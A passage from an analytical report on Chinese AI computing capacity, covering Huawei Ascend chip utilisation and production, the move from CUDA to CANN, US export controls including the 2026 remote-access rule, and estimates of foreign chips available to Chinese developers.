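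A fast chip is also harder to use fully than a slow one, so the useful FLOP/s that each chip delivers can be a better comparison. The 910C delivered about 135 trillion in the large test and roughly 250 trillion in *SLAI T-Rex*, while the H800 delivered 340 trillion for DeepSeek. Beam's figure was 290 trillion per GB300, less than DeepSeek got from the weaker H800, which shows how much results can vary on Nvidia hardware.

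The type of model seems to matter more than the number of chips, at least in this range. The 48% is for a small dense model on 64 cards, and Huawei has claimed over 50% for Pangu Ultra, a dense model trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. The mixture-of-experts runs all did worse. Most leading Chinese models are mixtures of experts, so the lower figures are more relevant.

The network explains only part of the low utilisation. In the large test, the chips spent 65% of the time computing, so eliminating all communication and idle time would have raised utilisation from 19% to only 29%. One reason is again a lack of memory. To save space, the system discarded intermediate results in 47 of the model's 51 layers and recalculated them when needed. Nearly a quarter of the arithmetic was probably repetition, which doesn't count towards utilisation.

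Another reason is that Ascend chips are good at multiplying large tables of numbers but much worse at irregular work. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the slowest operation was part of the backward pass for sparse attention, a method in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. This operation took 17% of computing time, and the circuits that do its arithmetic were busy for less than 10% of that time.

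These measurements refine the earlier cost comparison, in which a run on 910Cs cost 2.2 times as much as one on B200s, with both at 35% utilisation. If the 910C cluster reached 30%, the ratio would be 2.6, and at 19% it would be 4. Both ratios assume that the B200 cluster still reaches 35%, which Beam's experience makes a little doubtful for a mixture-of-experts model. Huawei staff co-wrote most of the Ascend reports, and developers are more likely to publish good results than bad ones, so average utilisation on Ascend may be lower than the reports suggest.

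### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and most AI code relies on it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A developer who switches from CUDA to CANN has to replace or adapt the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, and then check that the new versions give the same results.

*SLAI T-Rex* gives the best measure of how much this work helps. The engineers started with an openly available recipe for training V4-Pro on Ascend, which reached 11.7% utilisation. They raised that to 34.2% by changing how the model was split, rewriting kernels and merging many small operations into larger ones. The original recipe would have needed almost three times as many chip-hours for the same training.

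Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes a smaller project that used 16 Ascend chips to serve two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither ran correctly until Yu applied twelve patches to the serving software. Yu also had to leave off several features that speed up serving because they crashed or gave wrong results. The chips occasionally failed under load with uninformative error codes, so a separate program checked the system every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Some faults appeared only when real requests arrived, after the system had seemed to start normally.

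Both models eventually worked. Yu concludes that engineering effort, rather than hardware, makes up most of the cost of using such chips, but gives no estimate in hours or money. The conclusion is plausible for 16 chips but provides little evidence about 200,000. The project covered only serving, and Yu expects later software versions to fix many of the faults.

Liu and colleagues report that their engineers used to take about seven days to find a good way to split a 438-billion-parameter model across 4,096 devices for training, including hour-long trials on thousands of devices. The team then wrote a tool that does it in half a day, with slightly better results. They also had to make sure that a model learned the same way on Ascend as on other hardware. In one project, the two versions agreed at first and then diverged because the two software frameworks differed in how they applied weight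 decay, a routine adjustment that keeps parameters from growing too large.

There are few public estimates of the full cost of porting, but a rough calculation suggests that it is a serious obstacle for a small developer and a minor expense for a frontier programme, although the delay could still hurt. If the work took 50 engineers working for a year, at the $330,000 median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed for American staff, it would cost $16.5 million. That is about three times the rental cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run, but it would add less than 4% to the cost of a Grok 4-sized run on 910Cs, which is about $450 million. Porting should get cheaper, since Sun and colleagues have published their code and China Telecom has already used it for Xing4.

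### Mixed chips and several sites

A developer who can't get enough of one chip could combine several types. The main difficulty is that faster chips have to wait for slower ones, unless the slower ones get less work. In *H2* (2025), Tang and colleagues trained a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips of different makes, giving each type a suitable share of the layers. They report that the mixed cluster was up to 16% faster than the combined speed of the separate clusters, because each type could do the work it was best at. This is encouraging for a developer with leftover chips, but 1,000 chips is a small cluster, and every additional type needs its own software.

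When a training run is spread over several sites, the sites must communicate less often. Each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before they combine their results. The American company Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in 2024 on machines on three continents. The machines spent 83% to 96% of the time computing. By the standard rule, the run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of DeepSeek-V3's total. Larger models have more parameters to exchange, and copies that train separately for too long may learn less from the same text. The result is therefore weak evidence that a frontier run would work this way.

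## Which foreign chips Chinese developers can still use

Nvidia's H200 was the best American chip that Chinese companies could legally import in late 2026, but Nvidia stopped shipping it in November. Chinese developers still have the foreign chips they bought earlier. They can also buy chips at high prices on the unofficial market or rent computing power abroad, although a new American rule restricts renting too.

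### How the best legal chip has changed

| Date | What changed | Best Nvidia data center chip China could legally import | Its TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bars the A100 and H100 | A800, then H800 | 5,000, then 15,800 |
| October 2023 | US bars the A800 and H800 | H20 | 2,400 |
| April 2025 | US stops H20 sales | None | – |
| July 2025 | US allows the H20 again | H20 | 2,400 |
| January 2026 | US agrees to consider H200 licences | H200 | 15,800 |
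| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 | H200, but only on paper | 15,800 |

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced. DeepSeek could therefore train V3 on H800s at an ordinary price per FLOP.

A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, closed that route with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, which is roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

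Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes several more rules that BIS issued around the change of president in January 2025. In April the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales until the administration relented in July. By then Beijing had become reluctant, and Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

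Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse applications for licenses to export such chips to China. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, narrowly qualifies for case-by-case review, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is far over the limit.

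The export conditions are strict. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and an American laboratory must test samples before the chips ship to China. The volume of a product shipped to China cannot exceed half the volume American customers have received. The US government also collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

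Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing let in few of the chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import*, based on unnamed sources, describes a stockpile of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that total approvals might stay below 200,000, and that they should use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for serving users.

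On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and included none in its next forecast. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says China had largely refused deliveries before then, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

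American rules explain only part of China's shortage. The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that the H20 and H200 were both still eligible for licences in November. Beijing could have had far more H200s if it had wanted them.

### Renting abroad, and the rule against it

Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could rent much better chips. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, because that is a service rather than an export. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was among the top customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also said that much of Malaysia's new data center capacity, around three gigawatts, was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

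BIS moved gradually against Chinese companies renting chips abroad. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centers could be a sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed a year later that its licence requirement for buying chips applies to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Neither step clearly banned ordinary rental.

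The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) introduced a ban, or something close to one. BIS announced the rule in mid-November and published it on 19 November. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the center gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips involved. The rule covers companies with a parent in China, and those from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. A supplier counts as knowing if it is aware that such access is highly probable. BIS also presumes knowledge if the data center refuses to describe its customer checks,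 according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

Splitting the work between sites does not get round the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites can be linked digitally, for example by balancing workloads or copying data as a unified whole. Hiring someone else to do the training does not get round the limit either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access that a customer uses to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

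Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The deadline is 17 February 2027, counting from publication. The rule can also apply to chips that arrived years ago, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. BIS will consider applications case by case, according to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026).

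BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is, because it sees a high risk of smuggling there. Recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. That exemption doesn't cover the limit on remote access. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the only notable exception to that limit is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could therefore use a foreign cluster to choose videos for TikTok, but not to train a language model.

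The rule doesn't seem to cover data centers inside the United States, since the chips there haven't left the country. A Chinese developer might therefore still rent Blackwell chips in them. This is a large loophole in theory, but the developer would depend entirely on the United States for access to its most important hardware.

### What fits under the threshold

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a foreign data center reaches the threshold with 758 of them. If those chips trained a model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, in 16-bit arithmetic, they would do:

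758 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the same chips for a full year would give only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 2% of Grok 4's total. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was 2.7 times over today's threshold.

Newer chips don't help much. The threshold allows 333 B200s, which have the same combined 16-bit speed as the H100s. It allows only 222 B300s, because that chip's rating of 54,000 reflects its 4-bit speed.

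A developer could rent just under the threshold from each of ten unrelated data centers, for a total of about 7,600 H100s. It could use them for separate experiments or to run copies of a finished model for customers, but not for one training run, because sites that work together would count as linked. The rule therefore restricts training much more than serving.

### Estimating the chips Chinese developers have

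Nobody outside the companies knows how many foreign chips Chinese developers can use. The available estimates measure different things, and some count the same chips twice, so adding them up would be misleading. The last column gives each estimate in H100 equivalents, based on peak 16-bit speed.

| Chips | Number | Basis | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s for 2024 | over 1 million | Forecast of Nvidia's shipments | 150,000 |
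| Licensed Hopper chips, August–October 2026 | about 90,000 | Sales divided by an assumed price | up to 90,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | Two unnamed sources | 600,000, but not in use |
| RTX Pro 5500s on order | over 3 million | News report | about 900,000 at most |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | Indirect evidence | unclear |
| Blackwells in Malaysia for ByteDance | 36,000 | News report | 82,000 |

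The H20 figure is a 2024 forecast by SemiAnalysis. The second row is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales divided by $26,000, Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price in 2025. Some of the chips sold may have been H20s, which would lower the total in H100 equivalents.

The Hong Kong stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $26,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, more than six times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. Perhaps Chinese buyers haven't paid for most of them, or the sources' number is too high.

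The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card that Nvidia can sell to China without breaking the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The 2023 rules set a general limit of 4,800 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), less than a third of the H100's rating, so 3 million cards would provide at most as much computing power as about 900,000 H100s. Graphics cards also usually lack high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips, so these will probably be more useful for running models than for training them.

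Smuggling is the least certain source of foreign chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. More recent evidence consists mainly of individual cases. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the value of all the deals, so it is only an upper limit on the value of any chips smuggled through Megaspeed.

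A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives a rough idea of the size of the rental market. After BIS announced the remote-access rule, Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. At $35,000 per B200, that would be 1.3 to 1.8 million chips. The true number would be lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment and newer, more expensive chips. Still, Jefferies seems to have expected Chinese companies to rent far more computing power abroad than the 36,000 chips in Malaysia provide.

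### Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models

The best technical evidence that Chinese developers use restricted chips comes from their models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* analyses models with published parameters.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers. A formula generates them from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same seed and settings can reproduce them. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, and the resulting pattern depends on the number of cores. Hopper chips have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern, so the researchers could search for the seed and number of cores that best fit those traces.

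Researchers found a pattern linked to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released between April and November 2026. These include DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. The weakest of the six main matches was 49 standard deviations above the average for random noise, compared with about 8 expected for chance matches in the search. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

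The pattern shows which kind of chip created a model's starting numbers. The developer probably trained the model on the same chips but could have switched. The method can't show where the chips were. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that renting Blackwells abroad appeared to be legal at the time. The four companies may therefore have used smuggled chips, rented ones or both.

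Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwells each model's training cluster would need. It calculated training compute with the standard rule, and assumed 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months in most cases. The best estimates range from 500 chips for MiniMax-M3 to 3,000 for Kimi K3. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

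All of these best estimates are above the new threshold. If the developers rented the chips in foreign data centers, someone would now need to obtain a licence before they could repeat the runs.

Strong results from these six models are probably not evidence of what older chips can do. But not every developer has switched. The newest models the researchers could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all had the Hopper pattern, which could come from a weakened H800 or a full-strength H100 or H200.

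### What more exports would do

Selling better chips to China would greatly increase the compute its developers could use for training. On the same assumptions as before, a cluster of 10,000 H200s could do 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nine times DeepSeek-V3's total. The 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly willing to consider could together do 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's total, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong could do 1.8 × 10²⁷. But several companies would share the chips and use many of them for other work, so no single run would be that large.

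IFP estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get roughly 20 to 50 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. With unrestricted H200 exports, this ratio would fall to between about 1 and 7, depending on how many chips China bought and how much developers can use 4-bit arithmetic. In an earlier model, IFP estimated that exports of the half-size B30A could reduce the ratio from about 30 to less than 4.

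These models are useful for showing what unrestricted sales could do, but they are poor forecasts of what happened. The January rule capped H200 exports, and Beijing then blocked most of the chips the cap allowed. The B30A never became an option. Its TPP is 27,000, half that of a B300 and well above the limit of 21,000, so the United States would have to change the rule before BIS could consider exports of the chip case by case.

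### Have the controls worked?

The best-known paper arguing that controls on hardware are futile is *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), by Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie. It argues that Chinese companies obtain restricted chips anyway and use better software to get more out of the permitted ones. Its main example is Tencent, which trained a large model on H20s.

Much of what has happened since supports them. Nvidia designed a new chip for China after each of the first two export rules, and Chinese companies rented chips they couldn't buy. Six prominent Chinese models now seem to have been trained on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

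One reply is that the H20 was legal, so Tencent's use of it shows only that the limit allowed a chip good enough for that model. A lower limit would have prevented the purchase. Another is Hampton's point that better software helps American developers too. A third is that controls can be worth having even if some chips get through. The largest of the Blackwell runs probably used 3,000 chips at most, while OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra. The controls have failed if they are meant to keep Blackwells away from Chinese developers entirely, but they may well have kept Chinese training runs small.

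Prices also suggest that the controls hurt. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. That is about $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip. The H200 costs about twice as much per unit of peak speed as the Ascend 910C, even after adding the cost of a server to the Ascend's list price. Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if they could easily get enough Ascends, or if Ascends were equally useful. But Beijing's own import limits must have caused part of the increase.

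Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives have reasons to complain about rules that affect their business, but Lau was addressing investors as well as governments, and he would not normally want to exaggerate Tencent's problems to investors.

It is too early to know how well BIS can enforce the rule. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of it, since the agency had supported a bill that would grant it power over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. BIS also claims that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply a data center if a Chinese company uses more than half of the center's computing power. This claim will surprise many data center operators, and some may challenge it in court.

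The rule could also become part of a trade deal. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, and the United States has already reversed its policy on the H20 and the H200. A Chinese developer planning a large training run for 2028 can't be sure whether American chips will be available.

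## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by Epoch AI. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million, most of them several times faster than Huawei's. Huawei's output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, mainly because of a shortage of memory.

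### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry such as SMIC prints processor circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A memory maker supplies stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the dies and stacks on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose wiring carries data between them. Huawei's 910C needs two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so a shortage of either limits production.

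Chinese foundries are furthest behind in lithography, the step that projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. TSMC's leading processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC relies on deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has openly acknowledged this.

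DUV light is too coarse to print the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them one after another. This technique, called multi-patterning, works at 7 nm and, with more repetitions, at about 5 nm. But every repetition takes up machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin a die. Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, put SMIC's yield at 5 nm at about 20%. (This is Amit Kumar, a policy analyst, not the engineering professor.)

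Epoch AI says SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

### What a low yield costs

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. A simple model is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

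Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 mm² and a yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate, only 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work. The new Ascend 950 has dies of about 400 mm², and 35% of those would work.

A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, and each chip uses two dies. The table assumes a wafer costs $10,000, a little more than CSET's estimate for 7 nm wafers at TSMC.

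| Defects per cm² | 910C die yield | 910Cs per wafer | Silicon cost per 910C | 950s per wafer | Silicon cost per 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 18% | 7 | $1,400 | 25 | $400 |
| 0.13 | 42% | 17 | $600 | 43 | $240 |
| 0.05 | 72% | 29 | $350 | 59 | $170 |

Going from the lowest defect rate to the highest adds only about $1,000 to the cost of a 910C but cuts the number of chips per wafer by three quarters. Real yields may be better than those in the model, because a designer can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

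The table also helps explain why the Ascend 950 is about a third slower than the 910C. McGuire took the lower speed as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. At the highest defect rate, a wafer of 950s provides 2.4 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, so a slower chip can be the better choice for a company short of good wafers.

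But wafers are probably not the tightest limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. Even if each wafer yielded 7 chips and a fifth of those were lost in packaging, making a million 910Cs a year would take only about 15,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and other AI chips compete for the same capacity, and *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* (The Business Times, May 2026) reported that SMIC still had trouble producing Huawei's chips at scale. The 2025 wafer estimates may therefore be too high, but the same analysis identified memory as the more serious problem.

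### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Until 2026, Huawei depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in between.

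No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, had sent samples of a recent type, HBM3E, to several chip designers. Its yield was only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK hynix, and the samples performed more like the previous type, HBM3. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of the year and expand it in 2027. XMC, a smaller company, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output from it.

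Huawei responded by designing two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies. The 950DT gets the scarce HBM, with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while the 950PR gets slower memory, at 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei calls this slower memory HBM too, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones and laptops. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT already makes LPDDR in large quantities.

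Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts, but its slow memory doesn't necessarily rule it out for pre-training. It can do about 625 8-bit operations for every byte its memory delivers, close to the H100's figure of about 600. Slow memory would hurt reinforcement learning more, because the model has to generate long answers, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. This is partly why Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory.

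### Estimates of Chinese output

Published estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department gave the lowest, 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 and called the 200,000 figure far too low. Epoch AI later reached almost the same total as SemiAnalysis, but its estimate also uses SemiAnalysis data.

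Some of the confusion comes from counting dies instead of chips. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | – | 200,000 | – |
| Press reports | 200,000 (910B only) | 300,000–400,000 | 600,000 (910C only); 1.5 million (all Ascends) |
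| SemiAnalysis | 507,000 | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| McGuire's assumptions | – | 400,000–800,000 | 1–2 million |
| Epoch AI | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 are a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because TSMC had produced about 2.9 million Ascend dies before it stopped. SemiAnalysis counts roughly 2 million dies in the chips finished in those two years. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of the TSMC dies in packaging, the rest could have supplied all of those chips. SMIC did make some of the dies, so Huawei could carry part of its TSMC stock into 2026.

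Epoch AI divides its 2026 estimate by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 without more foreign memory, and that there would be enough Chinese HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. On Epoch AI's numbers, they were nearly right, because Huawei will make slightly fewer chips with HBM in 2026 than in 2025, and only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. All the growth in Huawei's output will come from the 950PR.

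Even 240,000 may be too high, because CXMT had not reached volume production by November. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* reports that large deliveries of 950DT training systems have been delayed until the end of 2026 or early 2027, though Pravda.ru is not a strong source. The amount of smuggled HBM is even less certain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the estimate speculative.

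Huawei's expected revenue is also hard to reconcile with 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Divided by 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 per chip, half the list price of a 910B. The 950PR may be cheap, Huawei may use many of the chips itself, or the estimate of 1.5 million may be too high.

Other Chinese companies add a little to the total. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it faces the same limits on yield and HBM. If these chips match the company's Siyuan 590, which McGuire rates at 80% of an A100, they would add about 14% to Huawei's computing power. Baidu, Biren and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are also increasing production, but there seem to be no reliable public figures for their output. All these companies also want CXMT's HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's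 share of it will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028.

### Huawei's roadmap and Nvidia's

Since McGuire wrote, Huawei has split the Ascend 960 into two chips and brought the training version, the 960DT, forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The 960DT should now arrive in early 2027.

| Chip | Release | Peak 8-bit speed (thousand trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) |
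|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | late 2028 | about 4 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

The figures for the 960DT, 980 and Rubin are from *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), and most of the others are from Epoch AI. The future chips may not meet their targets. Even if they do, the 970 will arrive about four years after the B200 with slightly less arithmetic speed, and the 980 will have less than half of Rubin's.

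Epoch AI expects the process for Huawei's 970 to be only about 20% denser than the 950's, although Huawei plans to make the chip four times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, rather than from smaller transistors. A larger die has a lower yield, and a larger package wastes more good silicon and memory when it fails.

Huawei's memory targets are more ambitious than its arithmetic targets. It plans for the 960DT to have more memory bandwidth than the B200, and for the 980 to have more than Rubin. But these chips depend on the type of memory that is hardest for Chinese factories to make.

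### McGuire's projection and what happened in 2026

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, multiplied each chip's TPP by an assumed number of chips. In the high scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In the median scenario, it makes half as many. McGuire assumes that Nvidia's production starts at 4.5 million chips and grows by 50% a year. Each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of the company's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

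Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls in both scenarios. In the high scenario, it falls from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median scenario, it falls from under 3% to 1%. Huawei makes more chips every year, but it moves from the 910C to the slower 950 while Nvidia's chips get much faster.

The high scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025 was less generous than McGuire thought. McGuire described it as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly the same number three months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the two scenarios for that year.

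TPP is also a debatable measure, since it leaves out memory and counts 4-bit speed in full. Epoch AI avoids the second problem by comparing chips mostly on 8-bit speed. It estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, which puts Huawei at 3.8% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% within the uncertainty ranges. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. If it used only Chinese HBM, the 2028 figure would be 3.2% by bandwidth and about 1% by arithmetic. All these measures use advertised speeds, which probably make Ascend chips look better than they are.

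McGuire left out other chipmakers in both countries, but including them would not help China much. McGuire calculates that Google's own chips added 34% to Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, which is proportionally more than Cambricon's chips add to Huawei's.

McGuire's forecast for 2026 therefore looks accurate, although Epoch AI's figures are also estimates and partly use the same sources. The forecast for 2027 is less certain because Huawei has brought the 960DT forward and Nvidia's more powerful Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly been delayed to 2028. If the 960DT arrives on time, Rubin will be about nine times as fast, instead of the 17 times McGuire expected. If half of Huawei's 4 million chips in the high scenario were 960s instead of 950s, its share would be about 3% instead of 2%.

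### The argument for many weaker chips

Huawei accepts that its individual chips are slower than Nvidia's. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2025 that the company relies on clusters of weaker chips to achieve similar computing power (Caixin Global, 2025). Verdict describes Huawei's aim as building large systems with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China.

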